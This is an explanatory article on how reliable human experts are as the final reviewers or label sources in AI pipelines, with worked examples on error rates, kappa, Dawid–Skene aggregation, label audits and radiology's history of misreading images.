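# Human Experts in AI Pipelines: Can the Final Human Judgment Be Treated as Certain and Accurate?

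## What does an AI pipeline assume about the person at the end of it?

In a human-in-the-loop design, a person labels, reviews or decides at some point in an otherwise automated process. Hospitals, police forces, road authorities and ecologists use such designs on images. Software goes through more scans, fingerprints or photographs than any staff could manage, and a trained person looks at some of them. Often this human stage is the final one, so the person's decision becomes the output of the whole process, and people who use the output tend to treat it as correct.

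In wildlife monitoring, for example, camera traps photograph whatever moves in front of them and produce far more pictures than biologists can sort by hand. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for sorting them. A detector marks every region of a picture that might hold an animal, and an expert labels what is in 50 of those regions. Software then compares each remaining region with the labelled examples that look most like it. If more than two thirds of those examples have the same species name, and the resemblance is close enough, the region gets that name. If more than two thirds show empty background, the software discards the region. All other regions wait for the expert, and the cycle repeats, with the expert labelling up to 800 regions in total.

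Deferral means sending the cases on which a machine has low confidence to a person, and it helped a good deal here. On a collection with 21 kinds of animal, about 7% of the automatic decisions were wrong. When the researchers made the software decide the deferred cases as well, the error rate rose to 14%, and the share of real animals it discarded as background rose from 2.3% to 7.3%. The averages imply that about 1,440 regions were still deferred at the end and that the software got roughly six in ten of them wrong when it had to decide them, so the pictures left for the expert are hard ones.

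The experiment did not test how well an expert would label these regions, because it used no human expert. Potlapally and colleagues simulated one by looking up the reference standard, the answers treated as correct when measuring accuracy. They acknowledge that they did not model labelling noise or disagreement between annotators. In this design, an expert's mistake would also do more damage than one wrong record, because each label the expert gives then counts as a vote in labelling the remaining regions.

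### Where the person counts as right

In some systems the person confirms what the machine has flagged. Queensland's transport department uses roadside cameras and image recognition to find drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seatbelt. The Queensland Audit Office, in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), counted human review of potential offences among the controls that support the system's reliability, accuracy and fairness. A news item, Seniors Discount Club's *AI image recognition technology used to detect traffic offences raises privacy concerns*, gives the audit's counts for 2024: 208.4 million assessments by the software, 2.7 million cases for human review and about 114,000 fines. Fines therefore came to about 4% of the cases reviewed. If most of that drop reflects reviewers rejecting cases, they do far more than approve what the software flags. When a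 reviewer wrongly confirms an offence, the innocent driver who is fined may complain, but nobody complains about a wrong rejection. Reviewers also cannot correct the software's misses, because they never see those images.

In other pipelines, the person decides the cases in which the machine's confidence is too low. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (Fabian, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for camera traps. The system writes a description of the animal in the picture and uses a language model to match it against descriptions of known animals. It does this five times and takes the share of runs that agree as its confidence. It accepts answers above a chosen confidence threshold and sends the other images to an expert.

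Fabian and colleagues reported accuracy above 85% on the 70% of images that the system kept. The score excludes the other 30%, so the expert's answers don't affect any number in the evaluation. Yet they describe camera-trap pictures as "a formidable challenge even for human experts". Darkness, motion blur and animals half out of the frame lower the software's confidence, and they hide the same detail from the expert.

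The person also supplies the labels that developers use to train and test the software. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, define "ground truth" as image labels that are "assumed to be correct". They question part of that assumption. They trained models on labels from volunteers, accepting a label when 100%, 90% or 66% of the volunteers agreed, and found that allowing more disagreement improved accuracy, especially on difficult images. For their main dataset, from Kenya, they measured accuracy against 10,260 images that an expert had classified. They measured the volunteers' disagreement but treated the expert's label as fixed, so a model that correctly identified an antelope the expert had mislabelled would be marked wrong.

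Experts can label a dataset by checking a model's suggestions, as they did for *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a collection of night-time wildlife photographs from Japanese farmland. They approved the confident suggestions in bulk and spent their effort on the doubtful ones. They corrected 68% of the labels in the lowest confidence band and only 1.15% in the highest. *SatoyamaCT* raises the concern that confident mistakes might slip through, and treats the 1.15% as a sign that few did. But a correction rate counts only the mistakes that the experts noticed, so this one is reassuring only if they caught nearly all of them. The rate would be just as low if they had approved pages of wrong labels without looking hard.

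### The assumption in print

Most designs don't state what they assume about the human reviewer, but *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) does. Its system extracts facts about battery experiments, such as a cell's chemistry or capacity, from the text of web pages and papers. It accepts extractions above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The calculation of how much error remains in the finished data begins "Assuming reviewer decisions are correct", so it counts only errors from the automatic decisions. The paper repeats this condition among its limitations and reports how often annotators agree so that users can judge the assumption for themselves. That is a fair way to handle it, although two annotators can agree on a wrong answer.

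The assumption also has a history in the mathematics of machine learning. For decades researchers have studied classifiers that may decline to answer, and the standard method gives the classifier a fixed penalty for each case it hands to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed that if a system's designers care about the accuracy of the final decision, the penalty should be the expected loss from the person's mistakes on that case. A fixed penalty gives the same result only if that expected loss is the same for every case, as it would be if the person were always right.

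One example is a model that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under the usual rule, it passes these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain guess. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) criticizes this older method because it "completely ignores the downstream experts" who will make the decision.

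Newer methods compare the person's chance of being right on a case with the model's, and hand over the case only when the person's is at least as high. But Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most of this work assumes the expert's reliability stays the same over time, regardless of the hour or workload. Their own notation uses separate symbols for the true label and the expert's answer, which an equation needs in order to represent the expert's error.

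Designers can assume that the human reviewer will sometimes fail. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that sends 27.7% of its cases to review, and it illustrates what review might achieve by assuming 70% correction effectiveness. No clinician took part in that scenario, so the 70% is a guess.

### Authority, accuracy and certainty

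People often conflate three claims about the person at the end of the pipeline, each of which needs its own support: that the person has the authority to decide, that they are usually accurate, and that others can treat their answer as certain.

Authority comes from a rule or from the system's design. For systems in operation, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) counts a human as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution. It compares this role to a gate, and the role of a human "on the loop", who can step in but whose inaction lets the process continue, to a switch. A required signature is a gate even if signing has become routine. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses a looser definition that covers anyone involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm, and it stresses that the definition does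 not require the person to be effective.

Supporting a claim of authority therefore requires citing the rule that grants it and showing that the person can actually change the result. Baum and Laux add that holding the position is not enough without the capacity, information and power to use it. A person can meet all these conditions and still make the wrong decision.

The person's accuracy has to be measured by comparing their answers with an independent reference standard, on the kind of cases they receive in practice. If software has already handled the easy cases, a radiologist's record on an ordinary day's scans is weak evidence of how accurately they read the scans a model could not settle. Working conditions also matter, including whether the machine's suggestion is on the screen. Qualifications and long experience are reasons to expect good results, but they don't show how often the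 person is wrong.

High average accuracy doesn't make any single answer certain. An expert who is right 98% of the time will get about 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, with nothing to show which ones. A perfect test score doesn't establish certainty either, because someone who errs in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting all 300 test cases right (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Treating an answer as certain requires a separate check of that case, such as a tissue sample after a scan. The alternative is to show that errors are rare enough for the purpose. A map of where deer live can still be useful with a few misidentified animals, but when a fingerprint match is used against one defendant, no other cases can offset an error.

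A pipeline that ends with a human judgment also generally needs a more competent person than one in which person and program pass the work back and forth, according to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the person as an oracle, a term from the theory of computation for something a program consults and whose reply it takes as given. In what the paper calls an endpoint action, the program does its work, sends the person one question and stops, with the reply as its output.

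### Why the assumption appeals

There are decent reasons to treat the expert as right. Experts were the standard before AI arrived. Biologists identified the animals and radiologists read the scans, so developers had little else to judge a program against when it did the same job.

Somebody must also be accountable. Under Australia's AI ethics principles, which the Queensland Audit Office reproduces in its audit, the people responsible for an AI system should be "identifiable and accountable for outcomes". A named reviewer meets that need in a way software cannot. But a person can be fully accountable for decisions that are often wrong, and Crootof and colleagues list accountability and error correction as separate roles among the nine they give for a human in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues cite earlier work on the "moral crumple zone", in which the human takes the blame while a faulty system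 stays in use.

The most practical reason to treat the expert's answer as final is that there may be no better check. By the time anyone looks at a camera-trap picture, the animal has gone and only the blurred image is left. Taking the expert's word may then be the only way to get a usable record. This is a good reason to use the answer, but not to set the expert's error rate to zero.

### Counting the errors

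A table of counts shows what makes up an error rate. In an invented example, a biologist goes through 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show a rare wild cat.

| | Cat present | No cat present | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologist answers "cat" | 90 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 585 |
| Biologist answers "no cat" | 10 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

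Prevalence is the share of cases in which the thing sought is present, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. A false positive is a catless picture that the biologist called a cat, and a false negative is a cat that the biologist missed. Sensitivity is the share of cats that the biologist found, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of catless pictures that the biologist correctly called catless, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%.

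Despite those high scores, only 90 of the 585 photographs labelled "cat" contain one. This share, 15%, is the positive predictive value, which is what anyone deciding whether to believe a "cat" label needs to know. Overall accuracy is misleading here because the biologist is right on 95% of the photographs, while someone who answered "no cat" every time would be right on 99%.

The positive predictive value also depends on which pictures reach the biologist. Suppose software first removes most of the empty pictures, so that half of the remaining pictures show a cat. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 10,000 of these would give 4,500 true positives and 250 false positives, so a "cat" label would now be right about 95% of the time. In practice, specificity might well fall, because the empty pictures that get past the software are likely to be the ones that seem to show a cat.

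Every count in the table depends on knowing which photographs really show a cat. If the biologist's own answers define which ones do, the biologist has no false positives or false negatives and scores 100% on every measure, no matter how many cats they missed.

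## How can experts' errors be measured when experts supply the correct answers?

Researchers can get a nearly perfect reference standard for some kinds of image without asking any expert. For others, including many medical scans, the best available standard is the opinion of other experts, so the error rate researchers report depends partly on how accurate those experts were.

### Reference standards, strongest first

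Known origin is the best reference standard. Researchers who run a fingerprint test collect the prints themselves, so they know whose finger made each one. If an examiner says that prints from two different people match, the researchers can tell that the examiner is wrong without relying on anyone's opinion. But *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) notes that knowing the origin is not enough to determine whether an examiner who answered "inconclusive" should have reached a conclusion.

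The origin also has to be actually known. In a hospital database, the only evidence of whose eye a photograph shows may be the name somebody filed it under. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) describes an audit of such databases. Software flagged photographs that didn't resemble the others filed under the same eye, and experts then confirmed that some showed a different patient's eye or the same patient's other eye.

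Researchers can also check an expert's judgment against a later outcome or a physical test, such as a biopsy (a tissue sample), a follow-up scan, or DNA from an animal's hair. These add information that the person reading the image didn't have. Their main weakness is that people don't apply them evenly. Doctors seldom biopsy a patient whose scan looked clear, so a cancer the radiologist missed may never be counted. Follow-up catches some of these, but a tumour found two years later may not have been there when the scan was taken. Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, note that a test can also be positive when the disease isn't visible in the image. In that case the patient's diagnosis was wrong, but the radiologist didn't misread the image.

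Some collections use a physical test only for doubtful cases. One is Camelyon16, a widely used set of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. According to *AI-augmented pathology* (2025), annotators supervised by expert pathologists marked the obvious metastases by eye and used an antibody stain that highlights tumour cells for the ambiguous ones. This is a sensible use of an expensive test, but it can't correct mistakes in cases that nobody doubted.

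An expert panel is weaker, because it adds judges but no new information about the patient or the animal. A majority vote removes one person's slips but not a mistake that most specialists would make, and panel members may be less independent than they seem. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three radiologists reviewed each X-ray without seeing one another's verdicts, but all three had to agree or disagree with the same suggested labels, which a language model had extracted from the original report.

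A single expert is the weakest of these standards because any peculiarity in that person's judgment is treated as correct when everyone else is assessed.

### When two readers differ

Hospitals often check radiologists by peer review, in which a second radiologist reads the same scan and notes any difference. If the question has one right answer, a difference proves that at least one reader is wrong, but not which one.

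Äijö and colleagues simulated peer review to measure how much reviewers' own mistakes distort the results. Their 100 simulated radiologists graded an injury as 0, 1 or 2, and each had a true error rate of 17%. The reviewers had error rates of 13%, 17% or 22%, so on average they were no better than the people they reviewed. Counting every disagreement with a single reviewer as an error overstated the radiologists' error rate by 9.4 percentage points, so 17% became about 26%. Using the majority of three reviewers still overstated it by 2.9 points.

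In the simulation, when the first reader reported grade 0 and the reviewer reported grade 1, the reviewer was right 60% of the time, the first reader 34%, and neither 6%, so about a third of these apparent misses were not errors by the first reader. Äijö and colleagues propose counting each discrepancy as a probability of error rather than as a full error, with the probabilities estimated from a few hundred scans read by three reviewers. In the simulation, this method's estimate came within 0.6 percentage points of the true error rate. The simulation drew its error rates from about 34,000 real studies, but real reviewers may share mistakes in ways that simulated ones don't.

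Disagreements between people and software need the same care. *Deep aerenchyma* (2026) describes a model that outlines air spaces in images of rice roots. Two biologists reviewed 23 images on which the model and the human annotation matched especially badly. They attributed 124 mismatches to the annotator and 112 to the model, and couldn't decide about 16. Treating the annotation as correct would have attributed all 252 to the model, more than twice as many as the biologists did. The proportions may not hold for images that matched better.

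### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Researchers often report agreement because, unlike accuracy, it can be measured without a reference standard. They compare either two experts' answers to the same images or one expert's answers to the same images on two occasions.

The rate at which two readers disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. When they give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore half the rate at which they disagree, plus the share of images on which both are wrong. Two readers who disagree on 10% of images must have an average error rate of at least 5%. Two readers who always agree could still both be wrong on any number of images.

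Checking whether experts agree with their own earlier judgments also fails to reveal errors they repeat. A radiologist who always mistakes a certain shadow for a fracture will be perfectly consistent. Inconsistency is more informative because it usually marks cases near the boundary between positive and negative. If a radiologist calls an image positive 90% of the time, two independent readings will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and differ 18% of the time. If the radiologist calls it positive 50% of the time, the readings will differ half the time. Hicklin and colleagues found that fingerprint examiners often failed to repeat their own borderline decisions.

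Raw agreement also looks better than it is when one answer is rare, because two people who say "no" to nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each call 10 of 100 images positive, with 5 in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that both call negative, so observed agreement is 90%. If each had chosen 10 images at random, both would on average call 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of images positive and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% negative. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This is a better summary of their agreement than 90%, because when one reader calls an image positive, the other agrees only half the time.

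Kappa depends heavily on how common positive calls are. If each reader called 50 of the 100 images positive, with 45 in common, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappas from a screening clinic and a specialist hospital is therefore risky, even if the readers are equally good.

### What to do with "inconclusive"

An error rate also depends on how researchers count inconclusive answers. Imagine that an examiner compares 100 pairs of fingerprints, all from different people. The examiner correctly excludes a match in 57 pairs, wrongly declares a match in 3, and calls 40 inconclusive. Most other examiners could exclude a match in 20 of those 40.

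| Treatment of the 40 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as correct | 3 / 100 | 3% |
| Leave them out | 3 / 60 | 5% |
| Count as wrong those that most examiners could decide | 23 / 100 | 23% |
| Count them all as wrong | 43 / 100 | 43% |

These rates measure different things, so none of them is the true rate in general. The 5% is how often the examiner is wrong when giving a definite answer on pairs from different people. The 43% is how often the examiner fails to clear somebody who didn't leave the print. The 23% depends on a panel's opinion about which pairs had enough detail, so it loses part of the advantage of using pairs of known origin.

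The choice of rule also affects how examiners behave. Under either of the first two rules, an examiner can lower their error rate by calling every hard pair inconclusive. If the same examiner calls fewer hard pairs inconclusive in casework, the test will understate their casework error rate.

### Scoring a model against fallible labels

Developers often measure a model's accuracy by having a person mark its answers as right or wrong. That person's mistakes change the score predictably, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out how.

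Let t be the model's true accuracy, s the chance that the person accepts a right answer, and a the chance that the person accepts a wrong one. A share t of the answers is right, and the person accepts s of those. A share 1 − t is wrong, and the person accepts a of those. The share of answers that the person accepts, which is the model's apparent accuracy r, is the sum:

r = s·t + a·(1 − t)

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a person accepts 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The share of answers the person accepts is r = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.9125, so the model appears to score only 91%. Even a perfect model would score only 95% with this person as judge.

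The measured score can also be too high. A model that is right half the time would appear to score 57.5%, because the person wrongly accepts more answers than they wrongly reject. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a true accuracy of 80% with these values of s and a. The person's mistakes lower the scores of models above that accuracy and raise the scores of models below it, which makes good and bad models look more alike. Two models whose true accuracies are 15 points apart would appear about 11 points apart.

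If s and a are known, one can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

t = (r − a) / (s − a)

Here the formula gives (0.9125 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.95, as it should. The correction fails when s equals a, because the formula then divides by zero. In that case the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so their verdicts contain no information about the model. When s and a are close, the correction is unstable. With a gap of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in r becomes an error of ten percentage points in t.

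A person can judge answers with high accuracy and still have no gap between s and a. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers judges about 95% of them correctly, but s and a are both 1. Choi and colleagues saw a milder form of this when language models judged one another's answers. Judging accuracy was generally high, but several judges accepted a substantial share of wrong answers.

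Estimating s and a is a bigger practical difficulty. In the example, assuming that s was 0.90 instead of 0.95 would give a corrected accuracy of 102%, which is obviously impossible, but a wrong assumption in the other direction would give a believable wrong answer. Estimating s and a requires a set of answers independently known to be right or wrong, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. Marking more answers doesn't reduce the uncertainty about s and a. With one fallible label per answer and no outside knowledge of the person's reliability, the true accuracy generally can't be recovered.

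The error rates must also apply to the cases being judged. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that a single correction may fail if a rater's error rates vary with the type of case. For example, a radiologist who rarely accepts a wrong answer about a clear scan may often accept one about a blurred scan.

### Estimating the errors and the truth together

If several people label the same images, their pattern of agreement can stand in for some of the missing outside knowledge. Dawid and Skene published the standard method for this in 1979. It starts with three unknowns: the true label of each image, the share of images in each class, and a table for each rater that gives the chance of each answer for each true label. For yes/no questions, the table amounts to that rater's sensitivity and specificity. The procedure, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for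 Strategy Research* (2026) writes out, goes round in a loop:

1. Guess the true labels, for example from the share of raters who voted for each.
2. Treat the guesses as provisional truth. Work out how common each class is and how often each rater gave each answer to images of each class.
3. Use those tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for each image. Multiply the share of images in a class by the chance that each rater would give their actual answer if the image belonged to it, then scale the results to add up to 1.
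4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of a set of photographs show a cat. Raters A and B each say "cat" for 60% of the photographs with a cat and 40% of those without one. Rater C says "cat" for 95% of the photographs with a cat and 5% of those without one. On one photograph, A and B say "cat" and C says "no cat". The weight for a cat is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009, and the weight for no cat is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076. The probability of a cat is therefore 0.009 / 0.085, or about 11%, even though two of the three raters said "cat".

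The Dawid–Skene model can do much better than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three raters per item, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%.

For a yes/no question, the method needs at least three raters, because two raters' answers supply only three independent frequencies and there are five unknowns (two error rates for each rater and the prevalence). It also can't determine which label is which. Swapping "cat" and "no cat" throughout and changing the error tables to match gives an equally good fit, so the analyst has to assume that at least one particular rater is right more often than chance.

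The important assumption is independence. Once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer must tell you nothing more about another's:

P(answers of A and B | truth) = P(answer of A | truth) × P(answer of B | truth)

Dawid–Skene assumes that raters err independently given the true label, which is often false for images. A dark photograph is dark for everyone, and raters who trained together may have learned the same wrong rule. Suppose that A and B are each right 80% of the time but always give the same answer, while C is right 90% of the time and judges separately. Half the pictures show cats. If A and B say "cat" and C says "no cat", Dawid–Skene counts the shared answer twice and gives a 64% probability of a cat. Counting it once gives 31%. Dawid–Skene therefore picks the less likely label, even with the correct error rates for all three raters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge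 via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three AI raters, two of which share training data.

In practice it would be worse, because the method also has to estimate the error rates, and raters who share mistakes agree with each other and so look accurate. With three raters and a yes/no question, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns, so the data can't also test whether independence holds. If all the raters make the same mistake on the same images, no calculation on their answers alone can reveal it. The correction with known s and a, by contrast, doesn't require raters to be independent of one another, because its error rates come from an outside source.

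### What audits of labels have found

Researchers have gone back to several well-known collections and checked the labels. The results vary enormously, partly because "expert-labelled" and "labelled" often get confused.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that developers have long used to train and compare image-recognition systems, is the classic case of wrong labels being used as correct answers. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 people with expertise in particular animal groups to check 13,450 of its wildlife images. They judged 12.3% mislabelled, with 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. Of the 50 images labelled as the endangered black-footed ferret, 48 were wrong, and almost all of those showed domestic ferrets. Members of the public supplied the original labels, so we can learn little from these results about experts' errors.

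Selecting hard images makes the problem worse, because a mislabelled image looks like one that models can't solve. *ImageNet-Hard* is a benchmark of images that recognition models tend to fail on, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of them have a wrong label. Part of that estimate relies on one annotator and covers only the images that this person could reach a decision on.

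Medical labels can come from experts without being expert readings of the image. MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of chest X-rays whose labels software extracted from radiologists' written reports. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists examine a matched sample of these X-rays, and the radiologists found an enlarged heart in half of them. The labels marked only 14 of those 1,080 cases as positive. Agreement between the labels and the radiologists' readings, measured by kappa, was 0.011 for enlarged hearts and 0.32 for fluid around the lungs. Of the 1,066 enlarged hearts the labels missed, only 55 had been ruled out in the original report, and the rest weren't mentioned. The doctors may have noticed them and thought them irrelevant to why the patient was there, so although the labels are bad for training a model,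 they are poor evidence that radiologists misread X-rays.

*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) audited 16,577 photographs of skin disease whose diagnoses came from the captions of two online dermatology atlases. Medically knowledgeable crowd workers voted on whether each label was clearly wrong, and the researchers combined the votes using a model related to Dawid–Skene that also estimates how hard each image is. They classed 32% of the labels as errors. Three practising dermatologists then checked a sample, but they agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, was 0.42), and their majority vote matched the crowd's verdict on only 67% of the sample. That is too much disagreement to accept the 32% figure as accurate, but it is just as hard to defend the captions as ground truth.

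Pathologists labelled the Camelyon slides, but even their labels needed correction. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, had a pathologist re-examine 1,399 slides, with a senior colleague checking for consistency. They found tumour areas that the original annotation had missed, corrected some slide labels and removed 49 slides, mostly because of blur or changes from earlier treatment. The ranking of the models tested on the collection shifted somewhat. Some of this change may be due to the removal of unclear slides, which makes the test easier, rather than to the corrections.

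Some audits find few problems. Two pathologists who reviewed 1,555 tissue images for *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* (2026) agreed well with the existing labels, with a kappa of 0.82.

Models can now expose mistakes in answers that experts prepared with care. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each with a worked-out answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists, the errors turned out to be in the physicists' solutions, and the model was right in every one of those cases.

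Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a larger scale in the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark. Physicists reviewed 98 questions on which a model's answers had been marked wrong. They traced the error to the question or reference solution in 86 cases, to the grading in 4 and to the model in only 8. Removing the faulty questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

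This kind of audit is biased if experts re-examine only the cases that the model supposedly got wrong. Corrections can then only raise the model's score, and the audit misses cases in which the model and the answer key made the same mistake. Such a coincidence is unlikely for a physics problem whose answer is a long number, but it can easily happen with a yes/no question about a scan, especially if the model learned from labels from the same kind of expert.

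The remedy is to mix in cases on which the model and the label agreed. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* (Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Three epidemiologists, who saw neither the model's answers nor the original labels, agreed with the model on 6 of its 11 apparent false positives and 3 of its 33 apparent false negatives. They also saw a parasite in 5 of 20 control images that were negative according to both the model and the original label. This was partly because they counted any recognisable piece of a parasite, while the original labels required its centre to be inside the image. Without the controls, all 6 apparent false positives on which they agreed with the model would have looked like labelling mistakes.

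## How often do doctors misread medical images?

Radiologists discovered how often they misread X-rays while comparing types of chest film. In the 1940s, health services were X-raying whole populations for tuberculosis, and the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which of four types of film worked best. Five experts read all four types for more than 1,200 people. Yerushalmy (1947) explained in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* that the readers differed so much that the films were hard to compare. Of 1,256 standard large films, one reader called 50 positive and another called 100 positive.

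The readers also disagreed with their own earlier readings. When one of them reread the standard films months later, 22% of the films he called positive were ones he had called negative the first time. On the other three kinds of film, he had missed between 24% and 30% of his own positive cases, so his inconsistency explained most of the apparent fault in those films.

Nobody knew for certain which people had tuberculosis, so these numbers measure agreement rather than accuracy. Yerushalmy worked around this by using a majority vote, counting as positive the 61 films that at least three of the five readers had called positive.

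Henry Garland, a radiologist in San Francisco, published a follow-up report in 1949. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) says the two investigations showed that readers disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian et al., 2019) gives Garland's result as an error rate, stating that radiologists misread 33% of the films that contained an abnormality, judged against a group of experts. Many radiologists didn't believe the findings. Garland replied that they had to take such a test themselves to appreciate how fallible they were.

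Radiology got this reputation partly because a film doesn't change and anyone can read it again. Garland also collected results from other parts of medicine. Shore (2007) repeats some of them in *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes*, including a 34% error rate in diagnosing heart attacks and a 7% agreement rate among five experienced paediatricians judging whether children were malnourished.

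### How 4% and 30% can both be true

Two error rates appear often in writing about radiology: 3–5% in daily practice and an average of 30% in retrospective studies. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) takes both from Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who has written extensively on the subject. The rates are compatible because the 3–5% is a share of all examinations, most of them normal, while the 30% is a share of examinations that researchers already know to be abnormal.

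A hypothetical radiologist reads 1,000 examinations, of which 100 are abnormal. The radiologist misses 30 of the abnormal ones and reports a problem in 10 of the 900 normal ones.

| Denominator | Errors | Examinations | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All examinations | 30 misses + 10 false alarms | 1,000 | 4% |
| Abnormal examinations only | 30 misses | 100 | 30% |

A patient whose report says "normal" might prefer a third error rate, the share of "normal" reports that are wrong. This radiologist gives 920 such reports, 890 correct and 30 wrong, so the rate is about 3%.

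Different denominators can reconcile these rates only if abnormal examinations are fairly rare. If a radiologist misses 30% of abnormalities and about 13% of examinations are abnormal, misses alone bring the overall error rate to 4% (0.30 × 0.13 ≈ 0.04). The share of abnormal examinations is well under 13% in a screening clinic but probably not in a hospital, where doctors order scans because they suspect a problem. So the denominators can't be the whole explanation. Retrospective studies also tend to collect difficult cases, and the rates from daily practice usually depend on a colleague noticing the mistake.

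One result in Brady's review shows how the everyday figure arises. Two observers had major disagreements on 5–9% of emergency department X-rays, and each observer's error rate was estimated at 3–6%. At least one observer is wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate, or 2.5–4.5%. The estimate is a little higher than that, so it allows for only a few errors that both observers made.

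The everyday rate doesn't apply to a pipeline in which software has already cleared most of the normal scans. If the same imaginary radiologist read 1,000 examinations, half of them abnormal, they would miss 150 abnormal ones and raise about 6 false alarms. The error rate per examination would rise from 4% to about 16%, even though the radiologist reads as well as before.

### Has the rate improved?

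Waite and colleagues write that radiology's error rate hasn't improved in seven decades. In Health Imaging's *Error rates in radiology have not changed in 75 years*, a radiologist says the same about important findings missed on chest X-rays. In an October 2026 review that draws lessons from human radiology, *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, Burti, Zotti and colleagues report more cautiously that human radiology's *discrepancy* rates have stayed relatively stable despite better technology, and they note that not every discrepancy is an error.

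I would not lean on the claim of an unchanging 30%.

Published error rates don't establish that radiologists' performance has not improved, because the studies behind them used different images, readers and definitions of an error. Waite and colleagues give error rates of 13% to 90% for academic hospitals, depending on those choices. The task has also changed, because modern CT scans show lesions that no film from 1949 could, and radiologists now miss some of them. Shore adds that more people can benefit even at a constant error rate, because far more are examined.

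### Cancers on earlier films

Researchers can use a later diagnosis as the reference standard by checking cancer patients' earlier images for signs of the disease. Brady lists several such studies of chest X-rays. Forrest and colleagues (1981) found that radiologists had failed to report visible lesions in 40% of cases. Muhm and colleagues (1983) found that 90% of lung cancers detected by screening were visible in retrospect on earlier films, in one case on a film from 53 months before. Quekel and colleagues (1999) found that 19% of lung cancers had been missed. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 mm, and their diagnosis was delayed by a median of 472 days.

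Much of the gap between 19% and 90% comes from different meanings of "visible". Someone who knows that a patient has a tumour in the upper left lung will look there and read a faint patch as the tumour. The original radiologist saw the same patch among many harmless ones. Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how well they would have predicted it.

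Harvey and colleagues (1993), also in Brady's list, measured how knowing the outcome affected reviewers' readings of earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers identified signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they didn't know the outcome and 75% when they did. So they spotted at least 34 of every 100 cancers only when they knew the outcome. The 41% is the fairer estimate of what the first radiologist could have caught, and it is still a large share. Neither number includes false alarms, because every woman in the study had cancer. A radiologist who tried to catch all 75% would have to recall many healthy women with similar-looking patches.

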